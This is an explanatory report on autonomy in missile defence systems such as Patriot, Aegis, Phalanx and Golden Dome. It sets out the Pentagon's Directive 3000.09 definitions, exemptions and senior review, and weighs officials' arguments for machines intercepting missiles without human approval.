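# Autonomous missile defence and the matching of machine autonomy to risk in military operations

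## How missile defences work and what autonomy in a weapon means

Missile defence means finding a missile in flight and destroying it before it arrives, which is called interception. Much of the work suits machines better than people, since a radar and a computer can follow dozens of fast objects at once. In 1980 the US Navy fitted the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea with a gun that could find an incoming missile, choose it as a target and open fire without anyone pressing a trigger.

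Hypersonic missiles have revived the argument over how much autonomy missile defences should have. They fly at more than five times the speed of sound and manoeuvre within the atmosphere, and some officials think a person may be too slow to approve each shot at one. Some militaries therefore propose matching a weapon's autonomy to the risk, giving it more freedom where a mistake is unlikely or would do little harm, and keeping people more closely involved where the danger is greater. Opponents want a person in control of every use of force. Both sides use technical terms that are hard to understand without knowing roughly what happens during an interception.

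### One interception, step by step

An interception is a chain of separate tasks, which soldiers call the kill chain or the detect-to-engage sequence. The US Army's Patriot system is a widely used example. *Patriot*, a profile from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts 18 countries that operate it. A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for an early version, only the control station has people in it during a battle. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles, and a third soldier works the radios.

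The first step is detection. People decide where the radar should face, and a computer then searches a designated block of airspace by steering the beam electronically while the antenna stays still. For a long-range missile, the first warning usually comes from satellites whose infrared sensors pick up the heat of the rocket motor.

The computer then joins successive radar returns into a track, the record of one object's position and motion, and projects where the object is going. SAGE, the network that ran American continental air defence from the late 1950s, already generated tracks automatically and showed its operators which defences were in range, as CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) recounts. The operators then ordered the attack.

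Identification is harder. Patriot sorts its tracks into six classes: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. Clues include an object's speed, height and path, and whether it answers the radar's coded electronic challenge, as friendly aircraft can. The crew can leave the sorting to the computer or switch to a manual identification mode. A person can also use information the radar cannot measure, such as a report that a friendly patrol is returning by an unusual route. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had by then studied Patriot for more than 35 years, assigns people the task of applying such outside information and context. Target discrimination is the wider problem of telling a real threat from decoys, debris, aircraft and anything else in the sky.

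Next, to match interceptors to targets, the computer ranks the targets by priority and works out which launchers can reach each one. In the 1987 version, a battery had at most eight launchers with four missiles each, so a large raid could force a choice about which targets not to engage. Militaries call a raid a saturation attack when it involves more missiles or drones at once than the defence can easily handle.

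In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot system fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Much of the dispute over autonomy concerns this difference in what happens when the crew does nothing.

After launch, the machine again controls the details. The radar guides the early Patriot missile towards the target. As the missile gets close, it sends its measurements to the ground, where the computer calculates corrections and sends them back. The later PAC-3 interceptor switches on its own seeker as it approaches and destroys the target by colliding with it. Hawley notes that an operator can still abort a missile in flight.

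In the last step, assessment, the system checks whether the target is still there and records the result. If the target has survived and there is time, the crew or the computer can fire again.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and supervised

The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American practice. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

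Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on the word "select", which the directive uses fairly strictly. A specific target group means something like one particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a general type of aircraft. If a commander tells a battery to shoot down any ballistic missile that enters a given area, and the computer then picks the tracks and fires, the weapon is autonomous, because the commander has named only a class and the machine has selected the targets. CNAS distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by the order of events. A person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses the target after a person activates it.

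An interceptor that steers itself during its last seconds of flight does not make the whole system autonomous if an operator picked the target beforehand. Autonomy also does not require modern AI. Gregory Allen wrote in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that the definitions in the directive's earlier text do not mention machine learning because ordinary software can be enough. His example is the Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone that can circle for up to nine hours, compare radar emissions with a stored library and dive on a match.

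Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems are autonomous weapons that select and engage targets without further input, but are designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement. The Pentagon's definition also requires that the operator be able to do so "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a stop button is not enough if the harm is done before anyone could press it.

Academics and journalists more often talk about a loop. A person in the loop must approve each engagement. A person on the loop watches and can veto. A person out of the loop has no part in the engagement once the weapon is active. The American CAPTOR mine of 1979 worked that way. It was anchored in deep water and built to release a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, matches these terms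 to the Pentagon's, with "in the loop" roughly equivalent to "semi-autonomous" and "on the loop" closest to "operator-supervised". The match is only rough because the loop terms describe the person's role, while the Pentagon's terms describe the weapon.

The official wording may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the Trump administration calls the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update the directive.

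### Why the operating mode matters

Autonomy is more a matter of degree than these categories suggest, and a military can automate each link of the chain separately. Patriot has one switch for identification (automatic or manual) and another for engagement (automatic or semi-automatic). One crew might identify every track itself and delegate firing to the computer, while another delegates identification but approves each shot.

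A weapon's technical capacity is therefore a poor guide to how it is used. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a family of attack drones from the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out its whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on each target. The Altius is thus reportedly used as a semi-autonomous weapon, and a change of policy could make it an autonomous one without any change to the hardware.

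Outsiders can seldom check which setting a military uses. In *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, Watts and Bode (2021) compiled public information on 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. They warn that many technical capabilities are secret and that the rules of engagement, which tell crews when they may fire, are also uncertain. A brochure may accurately advertise a gun as "fully automatic" without showing whether anyone runs it that way.

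### Three defences that can fire by themselves

Phalanx, the gun that the Navy put on the Coral Sea, is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre cannon with its own radar. It protects a ship against missiles and aircraft that have got past every other defence. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), an official fact sheet, gives a rate of fire of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, which works out at about 20 seconds of continuous fire. In automatic mode, the computer identifies the threat, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target. An operator can break off the engagement. In manual mode, the computer identifies the threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun.

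The automatic mode was designed for speed. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the Navy, Kunstmann (2025) describes such guns as built to respond faster than a human can to threats seconds from impact. In its fact sheet, the Navy calls Phalanx the only deployed weapon of its type that can do the entire job by itself. This is doubtful, since Watts and Bode quote much the same claim from Thales, the maker of the Dutch Goalkeeper gun. They list the Goalkeeper's response time as five to six seconds.

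Patriot followed in January 1984. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone authorised Safeguard to act, it ran most of the battle by itself. Hawley thought this reasonable for a system meant to meet the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost any risk of error was tolerable. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode.

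That changed after the Army began upgrading Patriot in 1988 to engage short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. In Hawley's account, these engagements were too complex and too short for a person to approve each step. Hawley also found that the mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence the computer's logic. In 2003, after a Patriot unit had shot down a British aircraft, commanders improvised such a point by leaving the system in automatic but keeping the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

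Aegis, the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, entered service in 1983. It links a ship's radars, computers and missiles, and can deal with many attackers at once. CNAS classes it with Patriot as a human-supervised autonomous system, with an automatic mode for raids that would overwhelm its operators. Sailors load rules in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine, about the speed, height, range, heading and identity of a track. When a track fits the rules, Aegis may, depending on the setting, alert the crew, prepare an engagement and wait for a person, or, in the setting called Auto-Special, launch a missile without further human action. In Auto-Special, people therefore decide which kinds of track to fire at hours or days before an attacking missile appears.

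CNAS stresses that crews can quickly take back control of both Patriot and Aegis, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation arguing for stricter certification of military AI, accepts that all three defences have long been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions. Both advocates and critics of more autonomy therefore agree that automatic fire at missiles has been possible for over forty years. Most of that experience is with aircraft, anti-ship missiles and short-range rockets close to what is being defended, and it applies only partly to the missiles now at the centre of the debate.

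### How ballistic and hypersonic missiles fly

A ballistic missile burns its rocket motor for the first few minutes, then coasts along an arc like a thrown stone. A hypersonic glide vehicle also starts on a rocket but separates from it, then uses lift to glide and turn in the upper atmosphere, which it either re-enters or never leaves. Rough figures for missiles of intercontinental range follow.

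| Phase | What happens | Altitude | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | The rocket motor burns | From the ground to 200 km or more | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Midcourse (ballistic) | The warhead coasts through space | Up to about 1,200 km | About 20 minutes |
| Glide (hypersonic) | The vehicle glides and manoeuvres in the atmosphere | About 20 to 70 km | Up to about half an hour |
| Terminal | The warhead or vehicle descends on its target | Below about 100 km for a warhead, lower for a glider | About a minute or less |

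Shorter-range missiles fly lower and arrive sooner. There are also hypersonic cruise missiles, which keep an engine running and stay in the atmosphere throughout.

Each phase of a missile's flight poses a different problem for the defence. During boost, the missile is bright and in one piece, and it has not yet released any decoys, but the defence has little time to hit it and may have to do so deep inside the launching country. In midcourse there is more time, but a light decoy balloon travels as fast as a warhead in the vacuum of space, so the two are hard to tell apart. In the terminal phase, air resistance strips away the light decoys, but very little time is left.

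The glider differs from an intercontinental warhead, which is at least as fast, in its flight path. It glides inside the atmosphere, too low for interceptors that can only home on a target in space and well above the reach of most ordinary air defences. It can also turn, so a defender cannot confidently project its impact point from its early path. Because it flies lower, it stays below the horizon for longer. The horizon limits a ground radar's range to about 3,700 kilometres for an object at 1,000 kilometres' altitude, and to only about 700 kilometres for an object at 40 kilometres' altitude.

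### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the American programme for a national defence against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. President Trump ordered it in January 2025, originally as Iron Dome for America. It would use layers of sensors and weapons on the ground and in orbit, so that a missile that survives one layer meets another. Its most novel part is the space-based interceptor, a weapon kept in orbit to destroy missiles mainly during their boost phase. No country had fielded one when Trump signed the order. Interceptors in orbit can pass over launch sites that no ship or ground battery could reach in time, but each is overhead only briefly, so the defence needs a great many of them.

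### Interception and retaliation

Officials sometimes call the destruction of an incoming missile a counterattack, which is confusing because the word also covers a strike on the country that fired. An interception is aimed at an object already in flight, and defenders who make a mistake waste an interceptor or, much worse, hit an aircraft or a satellite. Retaliation is aimed at territory, forces or people, and a mistake could start a war. In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and allowing a computer to launch interceptors does not give it any of that authority. Trump's January 2025 order listed the missile shield and a secure second-strike capability, meaning the ability to hit back after a nuclear attack, as separate policies.

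The boundary is less clear at the start of a missile's flight. A space-based interceptor might destroy a missile above the country that launched it, but this would still be an interception because the target is the missile. The same order also calls for means to defeat missiles before launch. Destroying a missile on its launcher is an attack on the country where it stands, even if the purpose is defensive.

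## The case for letting machines intercept missiles on their own

Supporters of autonomous interception argue that people are too slow to approve each shot and that, in missile defence, a machine's mistakes would do little harm. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the best-known version of this argument on a podcast in March 2026. While explaining a contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic, he described two situations in which a machine should be allowed to fire on its own.

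### Michael's two scenarios

The fullest version of this scenario is in All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), a transcript of the interview. China launches a hypersonic missile, and the defenders want to hit it from space. They have 90 seconds before it separates and releases decoys, after which they no longer know which object carries the warhead. A person could not react in time and might not be able to tell the objects apart by eye. Michael called using an autonomous machine here "a pretty low risk thing because it's in space", and added that the machine would only be trying to hit something that was trying to hit the defenders.

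It is unclear what the 90 seconds measure. On the podcast, they are the time until the missile separates, which means intercepting it during its boost phase, probably over or near China. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), published the same day, Michael gave the same figure for a barrage already "coming at us". The decoys also fit a ballistic missile coasting through space better than a glider. The scenario is therefore better evidence of what worries the Pentagon than of how any particular interception would go.

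In the second scenario, hundreds of drones attack a base at night while the soldiers are asleep. Michael told Pirate Wires that no human could defend against such a swarm, but an AI-guided laser could. On the podcast he asked who could oppose that. He was fairly relaxed about errors because a laser that misses a drone has merely missed it, but this reasoning doesn't cover a laser that hits the wrong aircraft.

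Michael did not extend this permission to all weapons. He described a "gradation" of risk, with less freedom for machines in densely populated areas, and said the Pentagon was developing procedures for each scenario. He said systems that pose a real risk to civilians were not ready and that the department was not debating their launch.

He also suggested that machines might eventually make fewer mistakes than people. He compared them to self-driving cars, which look frightening but may be safer than human drivers, and mentioned a Kuwaiti aircraft that had hit an American one by mistake. The hosts asked when military AI would be much more accurate than people, but Michael did not know and said it was "certainly not there" yet. His case for missile defence therefore depends mainly on speed and on mistakes doing little harm.

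### Porter's argument for full autonomy

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, had gone further in August 2025 at an online discussion among supporters of missile defence (transcript in Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors*, 2025). The subject was Golden Dome's command and control, the network that collects tracking data, decides which interceptor takes which missile and gives the order to fire.

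Porter began with the size of the attack. The existing American homeland defence is meant for a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. People in a central control room can manage such an attack with about 20 minutes for each missile. A Chinese attack would involve many missiles from widely separated places, and sensors in one region would have to guide interceptors from another towards many targets at once.

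The enemy would also attack the network. Porter expected satellite navigation to fail, communications to drop out and some sensor data to be false. Each surviving part of the defence would have to carry on with whatever information it had. Commanders would have no "common operating picture", the shared display on which they follow a battle, so nobody could see the whole engagement and take charge of it. Porter concluded that only "distributed, decentralized and fully autonomous command and control" could work, with no person in the loop or on it, and that engineers should design the data for machines to exchange, whether or not people could understand it.

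Porter's other argument concerned a single interceptor chasing a single hypersonic missile. The interceptor receives updates on the target's position until its own sensor can find the target. Porter estimated that, for the interceptor to hit, its sensor must find the target less than about seven seconds after the last update. This shows that the interceptor must steer itself at the end, but it doesn't rule out a person approving the launch first, as happens with existing interceptors that steer themselves. The argument from a large attack on a damaged network is stronger, because an operator who has lost contact with a weapon can't approve or stop a shot. People could still have set the rules for firing beforehand, as they do with Aegis.

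Mike Griffin, who once held Emil Michael's job, agreed with Porter about autonomy but doubted that interceptors in orbit could do what Michael's scenario requires. He estimated that a fleet of reasonable size would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting a shot at any given missile during its boost phase. He thought orbital interceptors probably could not catch a hypersonic glider either, and recommended launching interceptors from land and sea to meet it at an altitude of 30 to 60 kilometres. Time would still be short, but the interception would happen inside the atmosphere, so Michael's reassurance that it happens in space would no longer apply.

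Porter proposed starting experiments in full autonomy immediately, including against raids of about five missiles that people could still handle. She did not claim that the technology was ready, and she noted that there was little data for training AI in target discrimination, which she called the hardest part of intercepting a missile in midcourse.

### Guetlein's sliding scale

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said at a conference on 14 September 2026 that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with a shift towards "more and more automation" when the threat accelerates. The essay *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes his remarks.

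Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and accept that no human chain of command could deal with thousands of tracks in the time available. They object that Guetlein described a slider without saying who moves it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then undertake on its own, and what happens if an enemy learns how to trigger the change. They want rules written and rehearsed in advance, and point to Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds without human involvement. The comparison is useful for procedure but less so for risk, because a false alarm sends people to shelters while a false interception launches a weapon.

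A sliding scale also depends on having warning of an attack. If a surprise attack came while the system was on its peacetime setting, a person would have to approve each shot or change the setting in a period supposedly too short for human approval. The system could change the setting itself, but then a machine would decide when people give up control.

In his testimony to the Senate five months earlier, Guetlein did not say who would authorise an interception. His written statement, *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities* (Guetlein, 2026), described missiles that are faster, more manoeuvrable and more numerous. He wrote that the shield would "expand decision space", which seems to mean giving leaders more time to choose their response to an attack. At the hearing, he said he wanted to network the defences, "automate it", and use AI to get "a better fire control solution", meaning a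 better calculation of how to hit the target (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). No senator asked whether a person would approve the shot.

### The premises of the argument

These accounts differ in detail, but they share most of an argument with five premises:

1. An attack leaves too little time for a person to approve each interception.
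2. Machines can tell missiles from other objects well enough.
3. The target is an object and not a person.
4. Letting a real missile through costs far more than wasting a shot.
5. Rivals will automate their weapons whatever the United States does.

If the first four are true, waiting for a person's approval risks many lives and protects very little. The fifth adds urgency.

The argument that human crews have too little time to decide is a factual claim with two parts. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) quotes an unnamed participant in a Golden Dome industry event who distinguished a "quantity challenge" from a "time challenge". A crew with time to judge one missile may not have time to judge a hundred. Critics of autonomous weapons can readily accept the claim for a gun such as Phalanx, which has seconds to act. They have more reason to question it for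 missiles that fly for half an hour, because the time available to decide depends on when the defenders detect the missile and when they must fire.

**Target discrimination.** Deciding how many errors to tolerate from a machine is a moral question, though its error rate is a matter of fact. Opponents most directly dispute the machines' reliability. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes Anthropic's view that leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Supporters also disagree with one another about how to handle decoys. Michael wants AI to distinguish the warhead from the decoys. Griffin doubts that anyone can do this with confidence and would send many small interceptors after every object in the cloud around a warhead. That would take a great many interceptors, and Porter warned in the same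 discussion that a defence cannot use up its whole stock on decoys.

The premise that a missile has nobody aboard matters morally because a machine that destroys one does not choose a human being to kill. Many opponents of autonomous weapons accept this distinction and object most strongly to weapons that target people. Michael says Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for both of his scenarios, although the company disputes parts of his account. But the premise describes only the intended target. If the system mistakes an airliner for a missile, it will fire on people, so this premise depends on the premise that the system can tell missiles from other objects.

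**The cost of a miss.** Some simple arithmetic shows how much work this premise does. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real missile, *L* the loss if it gets through, and *W* the cost of firing at something harmless. Suppose also that interceptors always hit and that the price of a justified shot is negligible. Firing is then the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently when

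*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*).

If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a wasted shot, the defence should fire at anything with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a missile. On these assumptions even poor discrimination is good enough, which is why Griffin can accept shooting at everything. The result changes if *W* is large, as it would be if the harmless object might be an airliner or if each wasted interceptor left a later missile unopposed.

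An attack in Jordan in January 2024 shows the harm that failing to fire can do. Gopalaswamy and Dant recount that a drone reached a base called Tower 22 at the same time as a returning friendly drone, nobody fired an interceptor, and three American soldiers were killed. Shooting down the friendly drone by mistake would have done much less harm. At the Senate hearing Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary responsible for space policy, called the cost of failing to defend the country "infinitely greater" than the cost of Golden Dome. He was defending the programme's price, though, and his comparison did not cover the harm a mistaken interception might do.

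Factual estimates of these losses do not settle the moral question of how to weigh people whom a defence kills by mistake against people it fails to save. Opponents can agree that a nuclear warhead reaching a city is worse than almost any wasted shot and still argue that a machine could make worse mistakes than wasting a shot.

The argument about rivals is a forecast. Michael said China was working on swarms of different drones that coordinate with one another. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reported experts' warnings about enemy AI agents that act fast and recklessly without the same oversight. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, no country has yet fielded full autonomy from start to finish, and Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. This evidence is about drones and software agents, so it supports autonomous interception only indirectly. Defenders may have less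 time if an enemy automates its attacks, but not if it automates its own missile defences. Opponents of autonomous interception can also accept the forecast and conclude that countries need common limits.

### Out of the loop or on it

Even someone who accepts all five premises may want a person to supervise the system. Dan Wald, an AI director at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, told a missile defence symposium in August 2025 that AI could move the human "from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop'" for fire control. According to Defense One, Wald thought this could cut the crew from a dozen people to two. He also said the system would recommend interceptions, which blurs the distinction, because a person who must accept a recommendation is still in the loop.

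Others connected with Golden Dome have asked for less autonomy. In Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle DoD needs acquisition reform* (2026), Holmes, a programme official, described AI that would quickly "present options to decision-makers". ATARC's white paper on the programme, *Space Innovation & Defense* (2025), calls for AI to speed up detection and decision support while people stay in or on the loop.

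A person on the loop has no more time to decide than a person in the loop, but the machine will still fire at the missile if they hesitate. Supervision can therefore preserve the machine's speed while giving someone a chance to stop a mistake. Porter objects that in a large attack no supervisor would have enough time, or a complete enough view of the battle, to do so.

Supporters also disagree about what should determine the level of autonomy. Michael would allow more where a mistake does less harm, and Guetlein would allow more as the threat accelerates. In a sudden crisis, with the first missiles launched and airliners still in the air, Guetlein's approach would lead to more autonomy, while Michael's could lead to less.

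## Rules that tie the degree of autonomy to the risk

Michael's "gradation" is an informal version of an idea that engineers and military lawyers have worked out in more detail. A formal rule sorts weapons, or their uses, into risk tiers according to how likely and how harmful a mistake would be, and sets how much the machine may do without a person in each tier. The best-known official rule of this kind is the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the United States was the first country to make such a detailed policy public.

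### How a tiering rule works

Most schemes look at some or all of the following features.

| Feature | Points to lower risk | Points to higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A missile or drone with nobody aboard | A person, or a craft that may carry people |
| Civilians | Open sea or closed airspace | A city or a busy air route |
| Area | A few kilometres around a ship | A whole region |
| Duration | Minutes after activation | Months on standby |
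| Reversibility | Jamming a radio link, which can resume | Destroying an object |

The time available for a decision is harder to classify as a risk factor. A short deadline doesn't make a mistake less likely or less harmful, but it does increase the harm that waiting for a person can cause. Rules that give machines more freedom when time is short therefore balance the risk of a mistake against the drawbacks of human control, and they may allow a good deal of autonomy in a dangerous situation.

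A rule must also specify what happens when the features conflict, as when a missile is seconds away and there are airliners nearby. Some rules give a weapon more autonomy only if it meets every condition. Others let strengths offset weaknesses, which is more flexible but allows an official who wants a particular weapon to find a reason to approve it.

Each tier then has its own requirements. A person may have to approve each shot, or be able to veto it. Before the weapon enters service, engineers may have to test it more thoroughly and senior officials may have to approve it. Work done in advance can partly replace control during the battle, as when sailors load firing rules into Aegis long before an attack. But it can't account for something nobody knew at the time, such as that an airliner would stray from its route.

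### What the Pentagon demands of every weapon

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets general requirements for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It also requires high-level approval, known as senior review, for autonomous weapons outside a short list of exemptions. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or mines, so it would not apply to the CAPTOR mine, which attacked submarines without a human in the loop.

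Whether a weapon needs the review depends on which of the directive's three categories it falls into. A supervisor matters mainly because most of the exemptions for autonomous weapons require one.

Whatever its category, a weapon must go through realistic tests, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures. Its controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, with clear steps for switching functions on and off. It must also finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. In *Noteworthy*, a line-by-line commentary on the newer text, Scharre (2023) points out that the limit on area was new. In Scharre's reading, the Pentagon can't field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography.

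The directive ties the amount of testing to the risk. For weapons that go to senior review, the tests must meet a standard that fits the possible consequences of hitting the wrong thing. By that logic, a gun that might hit an airliner needs stronger evidence than a jammer that might interrupt a radio link. The directive sets no maximum error rate, but it requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Scharre expected these thresholds to help settle how safe the weapons need to be.

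Two changes of wording in 2023 loosened the standard, or at least stated it more candidly. The 2012 text required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon would work properly, whereas they now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. Under a new definition, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. Some such qualification is needed, because a defence could avoid all unintended engagements by never firing, but it leaves officials to decide what level is acceptable.

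### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central requirement of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people think it does. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive's 2023 revision, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop that has never existed.

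A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where to switch a weapon on, for how long and against which class of target, or an operator can exercise it over a single shot. Which is "appropriate" depends on the case. Just Security's list of factors to weigh includes the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment. Scharre notes that the 2023 revision left the phrase unchanged and calls it a centrepiece of the American position at the UN.

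A flexible standard is reasonable for weapons as different as a ship's gun and a long-range drone, but two careful officials could apply it to the same orbital interceptor and disagree. One might be satisfied with firing rules that people wrote and tested in peacetime, while the other might want someone who knows the circumstances of the actual attack. The directive does not settle which of them is right, so the outcome depends heavily on who conducts the review.

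### The senior review

An autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development. Emil Michael holds the research and engineering post, so he would help decide whether to approve weapons he has been arguing for. In a second review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes his place.

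At the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for "risks to non-targets". They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the developers must have shown that trained operators can use the weapon with appropriate judgment, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, and that someone will watch for changes in its data or surroundings that could cause failures.

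The timing of the two reviews allows for experiments. Formal development starts only after a programme has passed an early design stage, and the definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Lisa Porter's proposed trials of full autonomy could therefore begin at once and run for some time before either review, although using a prototype in operations would count as fielding.

An approved weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. For Golden Dome, approval to intercept a few North Korean missiles would probably not cover a large Chinese raid with better decoys, even if the interceptor were identical.

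The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive listed the reviewing officials jointly as those who could request a waiver, and it said that a waiver could not remove the legal review. Since 2023 any one of the officials can request a waiver, and the waiver clause no longer makes an exception for the legal review, although another part of the directive still requires the armed services to conduct one. Scharre calls the waiver an escape clause. Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for keeping it and for leaving key terms ambiguous.

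A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review has stopped any weapons, or whether the services have found that the weapons they wanted qualified for an exemption.

Horowitz told reporters that the 2023 update was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It made the review process easier to use, with a flow chart and a working group that advises on whether a weapon needs review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the clearer procedure was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". A clearer process might lead to more autonomous weapons, and also to better examination of them.

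### The exemptions in 2012 and 2023

The directive's list of exemptions is the part that most resembles a set of risk tiers. A weapon on the list goes through the ordinary approval process and does not need the senior review.

| Kind of weapon | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Exempt. If it is on an uncrewed craft and loses communications, it must not start choosing targets itself | Exempt if it has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously |
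| Supervised autonomous, defending places or craft with people in them | Exempt for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, but not for selecting people as targets | Exempt on the same terms, and the weapon may now be somewhere else on a network |
| Supervised autonomous, defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels | Not exempt | Exempt, with no condition that the defence be local or the attack time-critical or a saturation attack |
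| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment | Exempt | Exempt |

The new test for semi-autonomous weapons is broader than the old one. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its radio link would have an autonomous mode, and so would a weapon with a rarely used automatic setting. Scharre gives Aegis and Patriot as examples of systems with several modes. Neither could count as semi-autonomous merely because its crew usually approves each shot, though both might qualify under the exemption for supervised defence.

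The Pentagon's exemption covers the classic missile defences. To qualify, a weapon must be supervised by an operator, aim at "materiel", meaning equipment, and be intercepting an attack that leaves little time to respond or involves too many attackers. The equipment restriction excludes weapons that select people as targets, but it allows targets with people inside. Scharre's examples of permitted targets include aircraft and vehicles, which often carry people.

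The main addition to the 2012 text was networked defence. The 2012 text required the gun to be where the people were, and Scharre explains that this gave them physical control, so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. A distant supervisor depends on a working link, and Porter expects communications to fail in the kind of attack these weapons are built to counter.

Because of the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, a supervised gun protecting an empty boat has to meet fewer conditions than the same gun protecting a crewed ship, although less is at stake if the boat sinks. Scharre notes that the conditions are missing but does not explain why. If harm were the only consideration, the rule would presumably allow more freedom for protecting people than equipment.

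Only the last exemption lets an autonomous weapon work without a supervisor. The 2012 text gives some forms of electronic attack as an example, which would include jamming a drone's controls. These attacks fall in the low tier because their effects are limited and often temporary.

An exempt weapon still has to meet the general requirements on testing, training and law. The Pentagon's acquisition rules are also supposed to require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption without specific approval. The exemption covers only particular uses, so a gun that is exempt for defending a ship would lose that status if used to attack a port.

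### The revision ordered in 2026

These rules may soon change. The presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, set a deadline in early September for updating the directive, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported. The Pentagon appears to have published no new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest one available to the public. The memorandum also calls for annual reviews, which CSIS notes give the directive its first fixed revision cycle.

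The procedures for different levels of risk that Michael mentioned in March, as SecurityWeek reported, also seem to be unpublished. They could turn out to be a detailed set of tiers, or weapon-specific instructions that never become public. The White House memorandum provides for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues.

The memorandum's instructions could conflict in the revision. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. An interceptor that keeps working after every link to its operators has failed would probably not meet that definition, unless switching it off after the battle counts as corrective action. The memorandum neither repeats the phrase about appropriate human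 judgment nor orders the Pentagon to drop it.

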